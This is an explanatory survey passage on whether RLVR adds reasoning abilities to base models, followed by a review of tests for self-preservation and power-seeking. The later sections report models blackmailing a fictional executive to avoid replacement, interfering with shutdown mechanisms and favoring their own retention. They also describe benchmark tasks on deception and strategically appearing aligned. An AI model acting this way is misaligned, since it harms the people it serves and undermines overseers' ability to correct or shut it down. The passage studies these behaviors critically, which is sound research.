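Models trained with RLVR often check results, drop failed approaches and set subgoals in their written reasoning. These habits look like the pursuit of a goal, since each step depends on how the last one turned out. Some developers apply RLVR directly to a base model, without instruction tuning first, which makes it easier to see what RLVR contributes. Most of the evidence suggests that base models already have these habits to some degree, and that RLVR makes them more frequent and better timed. Researchers still disagree about whether RLVR can also add abilities that the base model lacks.

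### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known case, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The company DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters. Each prompt described a conversation in which an assistant thinks through a user's question before answering it, then stated the question. The model wrote 16 responses per question. DeepSeek used simple rules to score each response on whether its final answer was correct and whether it followed the required format. DeepSeek did not grade the reasoning or show the model worked solutions.

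The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each response's reward $r_i$ with those of the other responses to the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training makes responses with a positive $A_i$ more probable and those with a negative $A_i$ less probable. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and correct answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so $A_i$ is about 1.73 for each correct response and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing about how to get the answer right. A question that the base model answers correctly 5% of the time produces at least one correct answer in 56% of groups of 16. If the model answers correctly 0.1% of the time, the figure is 1.6%. RLVR therefore has to start from behavior that the base model already produces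 occasionally.

R1-Zero's average score on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Its responses grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives. Partway through solving one equation, it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back over its steps. DeepSeek took this as a sign that a model with the right incentives develops problem-solving strategies by itself.

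But some of R1-Zero's reflective behavior was already present in its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the pretraining text included many web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models and a great deal of mathematical and code reasoning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that when DeepSeek-V3-Base was given 500 mathematics questions, some of its answers already contained "Aha" and "wait". R1-Zero reflected like this more often, but its answers with reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

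### Counting successes over many tries

A higher average score could mean that a model has learned to solve new problems, or that it now reliably solves problems it used to solve only occasionally. To distinguish these, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ tries. If each try at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

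$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, its pass@100, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts, is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or about 99.4%. If training raised its success rate to 80%, pass@1 would be 16 times higher but pass@100 would hardly change. If training instead taught the model to solve problems the base model never solves, its pass@k would stay above the base model's however large $k$ became.

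Since nobody knows $p$ exactly, researchers draw $n$ responses, count the $c$ correct ones and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

The ratio is the chance that $k$ responses picked from the $n$ are all wrong. With 2 correct responses out of 10, for example, pass@3 is $1 - 56/120$, or about 53%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) used this measure to compare base models with their RLVR-trained versions. In one experiment, the researchers trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those and on 821 new ones.

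| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On new problems, reinforcement learning nearly tripled the score for a single try, but the base model solved more problems than the trained model when each had 256 tries. Models that other teams had trained from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 showed the same pattern. On the Minerva set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version when each had 128 tries. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, including all 19 that its trained version solved.

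Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes good reasoning easier to sample but that the base model limits what the trained model can achieve. Their results on MATH500, an easier set of 500 problems, fit this conclusion a little less well, because all six algorithms they tried finished slightly above the base model at 256 tries (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). They also argue that the base model would already write the trained model's reasoning, because it assigns that reasoning a high probability, but they checked this on only two problems. Their code and image experiments started from instruction-tuned models, so only the mathematics results bear directly on base models.

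### Could the extra successes be luck?

With enough tries, a model can reach the right answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that picked one at random each time would be right at least once in 1,024 tries about 64% of the time. Guessing may help a base model more than its RL-trained version, because the base model's answers usually vary more.

To test this objection, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 such problems it had answered correctly, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the base model had a sound solution for five of six problems, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six.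 Luck therefore can't explain most of the base model's successes on GSM8K, but the AIME sample is too small to support a firm conclusion.

One of the solutions they published shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as luck. The problem gives the number of residents of a town who own each of four items, and asks how many own all four. Qwen2.5-7B set up the right equation, added wrongly and got a negative number of residents. It noted that this was impossible and started again. The second attempt led to 900 = 1,924, so it rejected that too and tried another approach. It finally reached the correct answer, 73, but only because it had written 1,924 for a total that should have been 2,024, and 805 for one that should have been 905:

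$$1924 - 805 = 2024 - 905 = 1119.$$

The researchers present this as a correct solution. The method was indeed right, but two arithmetic errors happened to cancel out.

The example is more useful as evidence about goals, because a base model twice rejected a result that could not be right and tried another approach. That is much closer to pursuing an answer than copying a sample plan, as GPT-3 often did in Blocksworld. But the researchers picked this response by hand from 2,048 samples, so it doesn't show how often the model behaves this way. Qwen2.5 may also have learned to write this way from the instruction data in its pretraining.

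### Reasoning habits before reinforcement learning

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested whether four habits in a base model affect what it gains from reinforcement learning: verification, backtracking after an error, setting subgoals, and backward chaining (working back from the desired result). They used Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as $(30 - 25 + 3) \times 4$.

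Two base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, started with similarly low scores and received the same training. Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. Before training, Qwen already showed all four habits much more often than Llama.

Since the two models differ in many other ways, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on sample Countdown solutions that contained the habits. After the same reinforcement learning, it did as well as Qwen or better. Samples that ended in wrong answers worked as well as correct ones. Samples with placeholder text of the same length left Llama at 30% to 35%, so longer responses alone did not help. Llama also caught up with Qwen after further training on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text rich in the four habits, but not after training on similar text with few of them.

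These interventions are good evidence that the habits a model starts with affect what reinforcement learning can achieve. When Llama had learned all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened only verification and backtracking, while the other two faded. We would expect this if training kept only the habits that helped with Countdown, and it counts against the idea that such training makes a model more goal-directed in every respect.

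The experiments cover only one game and two small models. Llama's sample solutions came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Qwen-2.5-32B rewrote the mathematical text as questions, thoughts and answers, so neither was ordinary web text. GPT-4o-mini identified the habits, and automated judges can be unreliable at this task. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found that such judges could report the opposite of the trends human labelers saw in how often models revised their work.

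Models show some of the same habits before pretraining ends. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) reports that partly trained OLMo-2 models could sometimes correct reasoning that contained planted errors, and that they improved with more pretraining. On one code task, they learned to point out errors before they learned to fix them. Base models reflect much less often without a planted error. In *From Emergence to Control* (2025), pretrained models reflected without one in only about 0.6% of cases on MATH500.

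### Where "wait" comes from

The sudden increase in R1-Zero's use of "wait" was a large part of DeepSeek's case that the model had developed new strategies. Kou and colleagues tracked the word during the training of many models, including 18 trained with reinforcement learning directly from base models that hardly used it. The word stayed almost absent in 17 of the 18, although accuracy across all 18 rose by a median of 42.9 points. One of them, Open-Reasoner-Zero, improved from 10.8% to 91.4% on MATH-500 and used "wait" only four times in about 2.4 million tokens.

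In OLMo-3, the word appeared 0.04 times per thousand tokens after the main stage of pretraining and 4.03 times after midtraining, which included records of models reasoning. RLVR then raised the rate from about 5 to 12.7. The researchers also planted errors in partial solutions to see whether models would react. After RLVR, OLMo-3 was more likely to write words like "wait" following an error, but also when there was no error.

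At least in OLMo-3, then, the word came from training text, and reinforcement learning made it more frequent. The one exception among the 18 runs, a model built on Qwen3-4B-Base, picked up the word at a low rate, possibly because its pretraining had included similar text. A model can also check its work without using the word. Qwen2.5-7B did so when it rejected two impossible results in the residents problem. Late in Gandhi and colleagues' training, Qwen-2.5-3B stopped commenting on each failed attempt and just tried the next one.

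Visible reflection may not correct many errors. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that SFT on examples with more reflection mainly improved a model's first answer and did little for its ability to fix a wrong one.

### Similar reasoning by sampling alone

If RLVR mostly concentrates probability on responses the base model already favors, much of the benefit should be achievable without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by sampling whole responses in proportion to $p(x)^{\alpha}$, where $p(x)$ is the base model's probability for response $x$ and $\alpha = 4$.

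Suppose a model can write only three responses, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the last two start with the same word while the first starts with a different one. Raising the probability of each whole response to the fourth power gives $0.4^4 = 0.0256$ for the first and $0.3^4 = 0.0081$ for each of the others, so sampling in proportion to these values chooses the first response 61% of the time. The usual shortcut, low-temperature sampling, applies the power to one token at a time. The last two responses give their shared first word a probability of 0.6, so this method compares $0.4^4$ with $0.6^4$ and chooses the first response only 16% of the time. Sampling by whole responses therefore favors a first step that leads to one very probable solution over a step that leads to several less probable ones.

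Computing $p(x)^{\alpha}$ for every possible response is impossible, so the software revises a draft by cutting and rewriting it, much as Wang and colleagues later did with a reward model. The software uses only the base model's own probabilities to decide whether to keep each new version. The table shows accuracy on MATH500.

| Base model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Karan and Du's method | After GRPO |
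|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |

For both models, the method achieved about 86% of the gain from GRPO, though it generated nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. It beat GRPO on a set of programming problems, but GRPO had been trained on mathematics. Karan and Du report similar results for a third "base" model, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, but that model had already been instruction-tuned.

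Low temperature alone accounted for more than half of GRPO's gain, so the base models looked weak partly because of how the researchers sampled from them. The prompt also matters, and with a different prompt and sampling settings, Yue and colleagues measured a starting score of only 34.5% for the same Qwen2.5-7B. RLVR may therefore partly teach models to answer in the expected form and to stop choosing unlikely words.

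### A harder test in 2026

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Karan and Du's method on harder problems. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its average score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. Karan and Du's method gave no consistent improvement on AIME. It improved scores on MATH-500, but across three pairs of base and trained models the gain was only 18% to 27% of the gain from GRPO.

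The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because Zhang and colleagues compared the method with sampling at a moderately low temperature, which had already produced some of the easy gains, and allowed much longer responses. On AIME, the method raised the share of responses that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1% and the share with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%. Wang and colleagues had warned of this kind of failure, since a base model's most probable text may not be an attempt at an answer.

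To find out what the reinforcement learning had changed, Zhang and colleagues let the base model write and substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. They replaced about 4% of tokens, which recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model start with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% alone. Most of the later substitutions changed ordinary wording. When the researchers instead made the base model write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, its score fell from 10.0% to 4.5%.

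The trained model's advantage seems to come from many small choices that depend on how the solution is going, including reflecting at the right moment. It does not come from reflecting more often. Each choice changes what the base model writes next, so 4% of the tokens can redirect the whole solution.

The same experiment weakens the argument that pass@k reveals a fixed limit. At 256 tries, the base and trained models each solved about 61% of the problems, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted, but a combination of the two solved 67.5%. Its lead is statistically significant over the trained model and falls just short of significance over the base model. If that lead is real, the trained model's pass@256 understates how useful its choices are, because training also made its responses less varied. Zhang and colleagues caution that this does not show that RLVR creates reasoning the base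 model could never produce.

### Creating or selecting

In late 2026, researchers still disagreed about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new reasoning abilities or concentrates on those its base model already has. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a follow-up to Karan and Du's work with the same main title, says that a growing body of evidence supports the second view. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum can take a model beyond its base. Zhang and colleagues describe the question as still debated and cite two 2025 papers that support the first view. One argues that prolonged reinforcement learning extends what a model can solve, and the other that models learn new skills by combining old ones.

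The argument from combining skills is strong. Suppose a problem requires ten correct decisions in a row, and a base model makes each correctly 20% of the time. It would solve the problem about once in ten million tries. If training raised each decision to 90%, it would solve the problem 35% of the time. The base model could already make every one of these decisions correctly, so in one sense training only selected among them, but in practice the model has gained a new ability. GRPO could hardly learn this from the ten-step problem, because in almost every group of 16 responses, all would be wrong. On a problem with three such decisions, 12% of groups would contain a success, so a curriculum that started with short problems could work where training only on long ones would not.

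Both sides accept that a base model gives some tiny probability to almost any text. Yue and colleagues point out that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, and they limit their claim to a practical number of attempts. The dispute is therefore partly about how many attempts count as practical.

Yue and colleagues leave open whether much larger runs of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) would overtake the base model. Their longest run used about 460,000 responses and went through the same 2,000 problems about 29 times, whereas R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million responses and went through its problems only 1.6 times. Repeating a small set of problems could well have reduced the variety of the model's solutions, and therefore its pass@256, the share of problems it solves at least once in 256 attempts. Supervised fine-tuning on solutions written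 by a stronger model was the one method they found that raised the whole pass@k curve. It gives the model new reasoning to learn from, which RLVR has to find among the model's own attempts.

There is good evidence that short reinforcement learning runs on mathematics mainly select among solutions the base model can already produce. This evidence does not support the stronger claim that a base model's pass@256 limits what reinforcement learning can achieve in general.

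### The question supplies the goal

Nearly all of these experiments use mathematics or code, where the prompt states the goal and software can check the answer. Backtracking in such a task fits the definition of goal-directed behavior, because the model keeps working toward the answer when its first approach fails, but the model did not choose that goal itself. R1-Zero's prompt also describes an assistant that solves the user's question, so a network predicting what a diligent assistant would write would probably also check its work.

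Training could still give a model a goal that persists across problems, such as satisfying whatever checks its work. DeepSeek avoided using a reward model for reasoning tasks because it had seen models learn to exploit such scores during long training. The pass@k and sampling experiments can't detect such a goal, since a model with the goal of only passing the check and one with the goal of solving the problem would both submit correct answers. The experiments also don't measure whether RLVR changes how a model responds to offers of power or threats of shutdown. A better test would give a base model and its RLVR-trained version the same tools but no question, or change the question halfway through, and compare what they do next.

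## Self-preservation and power-seeking after each stage of training

Researchers have tested whether training makes models more inclined to avoid shutdown or gather power by putting them in fictional situations where such behavior would help an AI. The results don't show a steady rise from one stage of training to the next. In OLMo-3-7B-Think, the behavior became more common after DPO, then fell below its starting level by the end of RLVR. Few of these tests have included base models, and the best-known results all come from finished products.

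### Why different goals might favor survival

Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that agents with very different goals would have reason to seek the same few things, such as resources and continued operation, because these help with almost any goal. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. Suppose an agent's goal has a probability $p_{\text{on}}$ of coming about if the agent keeps running and $p_{\text{off}}$ if someone shuts it down. Resisting shutdown also has a cost $c$, perhaps because people would notice and stop cooperating. Resistance makes sense when

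$$p_{\text{on}} - p_{\text{off}} > c.$$

For an agent translating a novel, the probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.2. With a cost of 0.1, the agent should resist. The same reasoning would apply to an agent planting a forest. But if a better translator with the same goal were about to take over, $p_{\text{off}}$ might be 0.95, and the agent should welcome the change.

The argument is less general than it may sound. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) cites philosophers who have challenged it, including J. Dmitri Gallow, who argues that agents with different goals may just as naturally pursue different intermediate steps. The inequality also doesn't apply to a network that is indifferent to outcomes, as a pure predictor would be.

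If this argument is right, such behavior should appear during reinforcement learning, because that stage trains a model toward results. But rewarding a model for correct mathematics answers gives it little reason to care about survival. Shutting the model down after it submits a correct answer doesn't make the answer wrong, so $p_{\text{on}}$ and $p_{\text{off}}$ are the same.

### Seventy-six tasks and a judge

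Yufei He and colleagues built the InstrumentalEval benchmark in 2025 to test whether models trained with reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its 76 tasks fall into six categories: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, self-replication, hiding unwanted behavior, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. The tested model responds to each task, and another model judges whether the response shows the behavior.

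In one task, the model manages three people on a five-day project and must report to its boss every day. One of the three falls ill on the first day. According to the prompt, the boss cares only about results and may replace the model if the project seems likely to fail. A report that hides the delay would count as strategically appearing aligned.

Some prompts come close to asking for the behavior. In a task about a climate conference that skeptics plan to attend, the model has to describe its plans, including "any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice". A model that follows instructions well could get a high score here just by answering the question. The model takes no real action in any of the tasks, so the benchmark measures what it writes about its plans.

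### OLMo-3 from SFT to the end of RLVR

Alparslan and colleagues followed one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its post-training by testing 16 checkpoints on the same 76 tasks. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 1, and the instrumental rate is the share of responses that scored at least 0.5. Each task accounts for about 1.3 percentage points of the rate. The table shows some of the checkpoints.

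| Checkpoint | Instrumental rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| After DPO | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| RLVR step 50 | 38.2% | 27.6–50.0% |
| RLVR step 175 | 34.2% | 23.7–44.7% |
| RLVR step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| RLVR step 275 | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| RLVR step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| RLVR step 1375 | 17.1% | 9.2–25.0% |
| Final release | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

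Alparslan and colleagues describe the rate as rising during DPO and early RLVR, then declining. But it had already reached 38.2% before RLVR began, and it stayed between 34% and 41% at every checkpoint up to step 450 except step 200. The score at step 200 was the highest of 14 during RLVR, but it was only six tasks above the next checkpoint tested, so the peak may well be noise. There is little evidence that early RLVR added to the effect of DPO.

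Even the rise after DPO is uncertain. From SFT to DPO, 18 tasks changed from non-instrumental to instrumental, and 8 changed the other way. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 8% of the time.

The decline during RLVR is clearer. The rate fell from 38.2% after DPO, the preceding stage, to 11.8% after RLVR, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. Alparslan and colleagues instead compare the final model with the SFT checkpoint, which gives a smaller difference. Their abstract reports p-values of 0.015 and 0.03, while the body reports 0.009 and 0.02 for what seem to be the same two tests. The discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion. Thirteen tasks changed from instrumental to non-instrumental and three changed the other way, and a split this uneven would happen by chance only about 2% of the time.

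The rate for the larger OLMo-3-32B-Think also fell, from 35.5% after SFT (25.0–46.1%) to 22.4% at the end of training (13.2–32.9%). Seventeen tasks changed in one direction and 7 in the other, a split with about a 6% probability under the same assumption. Alparslan and colleagues tested no checkpoints in between, so it is unknown whether the 32B model's rate also rose after DPO.

### One judge, short answers and leading prompts

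Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the same responses as a check on GPT-4o. The two judges agreed on 68.75% of the labels on average, with 55.26% agreement at the step-200 peak and 88.16% for the final model. Alparslan and colleagues describe this as moderate agreement and suggest that the final model's answers were easier to classify.

A more serious problem is that Gemini appears to have flagged almost no responses at any checkpoint. After SFT, GPT-4o flagged 25.0% of responses and the judges agreed on 75.0%. For the final model, GPT-4o flagged 11.8% and they agreed on 88.2%. Each pair adds up to 100%, as it would if Gemini had flagged nothing, and the totals at the other checkpoints are close to 100%. The average difference between the judges' scores also equals GPT-4o's average score both after SFT (0.303) and for the final model (0.224), as we would expect if Gemini had scored nearly every response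 as 0. Either Gemini detected almost no instrumental behavior at any stage or something went wrong with its scoring. In both cases, the trend depends entirely on GPT-4o's judgment, and the higher agreement on the final model doesn't support it.

The decline may also come from the 1,024-token limit on responses, which is short for a model trained to reason at length before it answers. If OLMo-3's reasoning grew longer during RLVR, as R1-Zero's did, the limit would have cut off more of its responses before they reached a plan, leaving GPT-4o less to flag. This would be easy to check by repeating the test with a much higher limit.

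The researchers also considered whether the tone of the prompts explained the trend. They labeled 41 of the 76 prompts as harmful in tone and noted which ones served a social good or treated people as obstacles. Together, these features explained about 15% of the variation in scores. Since every checkpoint received the same prompts, tone could explain a change between checkpoints only if training had changed the model's sensitivity to it.

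As a further check, the researchers used a method that finds patterns in the scores associated with harmful prompts and removes them. At each of the 16 checkpoints, the average score was the same before and after removal, to three decimal places. However, if the software subtracted each checkpoint's average before removing the patterns and restored it afterward, the averages would match automatically and the check could not have failed.

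None of the checkpoints came from before SFT, so the 25.0% could reflect pretraining, SFT or both. The study can show only what changed in post-training after SFT.

### Base models on the same tasks

Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, ran InstrumentalEval on the base, Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3 at two sizes. Each prompt ended with a short instruction telling the model either to put completing its objective first and preserve its ability to act, or to be transparent and accept human overrides. GPT-5.2 judged the responses.

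| Qwen3 model | Pushed toward instrumental behavior | Pushed away from it | Difference | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B base | 65.9% | 23.5% | 42.4 | 44.7% |
| 4B Instruct | 71.8% | 4.2% | 67.6 | 38.0% |
| 4B Thinking | 81.7% | 9.9% | 71.8 | 45.8% |
| 30B base | 60.0% | 25.4% | 34.7 | 42.7% |
| 30B Instruct | 81.7% | 2.8% | 78.9 | 42.3% |
| 30B Thinking | 73.2% | 4.2% | 69.0 | 38.7% |

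The post-trained models showed more instrumental behavior than the base models when the prompt encouraged it and much less when the prompt discouraged it. The averages in the last column are all between 38% and 46%, with no clear difference between base and post-trained models. Post-training seems to have made instrumental behavior in these models depend more on the instructions, without making it more or less common overall.

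Hoscilowicz did not test a neutral prompt, so that average does not show what rate a model would have with one. The base models' rate was still 24% to 25% after they were told not to behave this way. They may have tended to predict that an AI in such a story would scheme, or the instruction may have had little effect on their output. Some of the drop in the 30B post-trained models came from refusals, which made up about a fifth of their responses when the prompt discouraged instrumental behavior.

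The base models' rates also exclude responses that GPT-5.2 judged nonsensical. The 4B base model's rate of 65.9% must be 29 of 44 usable responses, so more than a third of its responses under that prompt were unusable. If the tasks it failed to answer sensibly differed from the rest, its rate isn't comparable with the other models' rates.

An older result suggests that preference training can increase stated self-preservation. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) reports that Perez and colleagues, using model-written evaluations, found that models with more RLHF training more often said they preferred to avoid shutdown. This resembles the rise in OLMo-3 after DPO. But those evaluations were questionnaires, and a model can learn to answer as a character that wants to survive without becoming more likely to act to preserve itself.

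### Blackmail by finished models

Tests of models acting as agents have produced more alarming results. In 2025, Anthropic had 16 models play Alex, an AI that handles a fictional company's email. In the main version, the prompt gave Alex the goal of serving American interests. Alex then learned from the emails that the company was changing direction, that an executive would replace Alex that afternoon with a system that had different goals, and that the executive was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, while GPT-4o did so in 15% and Llama 4 Maverick in none.

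A 2026 replication, *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters*, ran the scenario on seven smaller models. Gemma 3 12B blackmailed in 28% of runs, Ministral 8B in 18%, and Llama 3.1 70B in 3%, while three other models never did. Size alone doesn't determine the rate, since Gemma blackmailed far more often than the much larger Llama. But all the models in both studies had gone through post-training, so this comparison can't show which stage of training was responsible.

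Both studies included a version that comes close to testing for instrumental reasoning. In this version, Alex still faced replacement, but the prompt gave it no goal, and the emails said the new system had the same priorities. By the earlier inequality, Alex had little or nothing to gain from staying on.

| Model | Replacement with different goals | Replacement with the same goals |
|---|---|---|
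| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 28% | 1% |
| Ministral 8B | 18% | 0% |

Much as the instrumental argument predicts, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the smaller models almost stopped blackmailing once survival no longer served a goal, but Claude Opus 4 did not. In their written reasoning, some models doubted that the replacement had the same priorities, and others called self-preservation critical without explaining why. Anthropic suspects a mixture of causes, including faulty reasoning and the models' suspicion of the setup.

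The comparison is imperfect because removing Alex's goal also removed much of the story's conflict, so a model predicting what happens next in a thriller would also find blackmail less likely. Anthropic acknowledges that putting so many relevant details close together may have led models to use them all. Its researchers also repeatedly revised the prompts to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 misbehave, and tried to remove every other way for Alex to protect its goal. When the emails contained neither a threat nor a conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone.

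As with Qwen3 on InstrumentalEval, much of the behavior also depended on what the prompt allowed. Adding three safety rules, including a direct instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage, reduced Claude Opus 4's rate from 96% to 37%. In the replication, adding three lines that said all strategies were acceptable raised Ministral 8B's rate from 18% to 68%, and safety instructions lowered it to 8%.

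Further post-training can remove the blackmail altogether. Kutasov and colleagues report that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. But Haiku 4.5 and the slightly older Sonnet 4.5 were trained on similar scenarios. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero, yet they found that it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those in its training. A very low blackmail rate may therefore reflect training on similar scenarios. It also doesn't show how much of the original behavior came from pretraining text about AI and how much from later training.

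### Shutdown during an unfinished task

Models can also resist shutdown because they are trying to follow conflicting instructions. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave models a task and set up a mechanism that would shut them down before they finished. Some models interfered with the mechanism in up to 97% of runs, even though the prompt told them not to. The rates varied with the strength and clarity of this instruction, and models were less likely to obey it when it was in the system prompt, where developers normally put their most important rules.

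Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, found that the resistance disappeared when the prompt made clear that allowing shutdown took priority over the task, and did not return when they told the model that it would be wiped and replaced. It also disappeared when they removed the conflict with the task. A model with a strong survival drive should have resisted in at least some of these cases. For the setup they studied, it therefore seems more likely that the model was unsure which instruction mattered more, as they suggest. Their explanation is less convincing for models that interfered in nearly every run despite an explicit instruction.

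### Does a model defend itself or its role?

A model can also favor its own survival without threatening anyone. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models whether a company should replace one AI system with another that scored up to 5 percentage points higher on average. Each model considered the same test scores twice, once as the current system and once as its proposed replacement. The self-preservation rate is the share of 1,000 scenarios in which a model recommended keeping the current system when in that role, but recommended the switch when in the role of the replacement. Random answers would give a rate of 25%.

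Rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 that answers without reasoning first, and more than half of the models scored above 40%. In the role of the current system, models often mentioned switching costs that were not in the prompt, but they dismissed such costs in the role of the new system.

This inconsistency may come from arguing for an assigned role rather than from self-preservation. Migliarini and colleagues tried to address this by asking the models to judge as outsiders, and found that their verdicts generally matched those they gave as the newcomer. But the newcomer always had the better scores, so a model arguing for the newcomer would agree with a fair judge anyway. A better control would have the model argue for a system other than itself. If it defended that system just as strongly, self-preservation would not be needed to explain the results.

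The study includes no base models, and its comparison of two models made from the same base model doesn't clearly show an effect of reinforcement learning. Qwen3-30B-Instruct had a rate of 76.6% and the Thinking version had a rate of 33.2%, but much of this gap may come from reasoning before answering, regardless of how the model was trained to do so. Qwen3-8B, with the same weights, scored 41.6% when it could reason first and 85.6% when the researchers turned reasoning off. Similarly, the rate for gpt-oss-20b fell from 69.8% to 37.9% when they raised its reasoning setting from low to high.

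A low rate isn't necessarily a sign of good judgment either. In 23.7% of scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 voted against whichever system it was assigned to be, and in a version with real benchmark results it often agreed to be replaced by systems with lower scores. Some small models had low rates because they didn't understand that "your system" referred to them, so they judged the two systems as an outsider would. A base model could easily make the same mistake, so researchers testing one will first need to check that it is answering as the system in the prompt.

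## How steadily post-trained agents pursue a given goal

A model that blackmails someone to avoid being replaced may have a goal, but that one choice is weak evidence that it would keep pursuing the goal over many steps. Researchers have better tests of steady pursuit for ordinary assigned goals, such as building a tower or reaching a square on a grid. These tests set a high standard for evidence about base models, but researchers seem to have run them only on post-trained models.

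### Separating effort from ability

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues separate goal-directedness from ability by comparing a model's score with the score it should get if it fully used its abilities:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{predicted}} - R_{\text{random}}}.$$

$R_{\text{actual}}$ is the model's average score on a task, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the average score from random choices, and $R_{\text{predicted}}$ is the average score for an agent that fully uses the model's skills. The metric is 1 when the model fully uses its skills, even if it does the task badly, and 0 when it does no better than chance.

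In the simplest task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of the available blocks, which are between 5 and 10 cm high. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading is typically off by about 10%. For an 8 cm block, averaging four readings reduces the typical error from 0.8 cm to 0.4 cm.

The researchers compute the predicted score in three steps:

1. They ask the model only to estimate the height of one block, and record its errors over many trials.
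2. They simulate an agent that makes errors of the same size on every block and then picks the two that seem tallest.
3. They average the heights of the simulated towers.

Suppose there are five blocks. Two random blocks have an average combined height of 15 cm, while the two tallest average 17.5 cm. If a model's measuring errors lead to a prediction of 17.3 cm, but its real towers average only 16.6 cm, its score is

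$$\frac{16.6 - 15}{17.3 - 15} \approx 0.70.$$

A second model might measure so badly that the prediction is only 16.5 cm. If its towers also average 16.5 cm, it scores 1, even though its towers are slightly shorter than the first model's.

Everitt and colleagues used three other tasks. In one, the model divided the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In another, it also had to build the towers while software replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant text from Wikipedia. The last combined measuring, planning and building.

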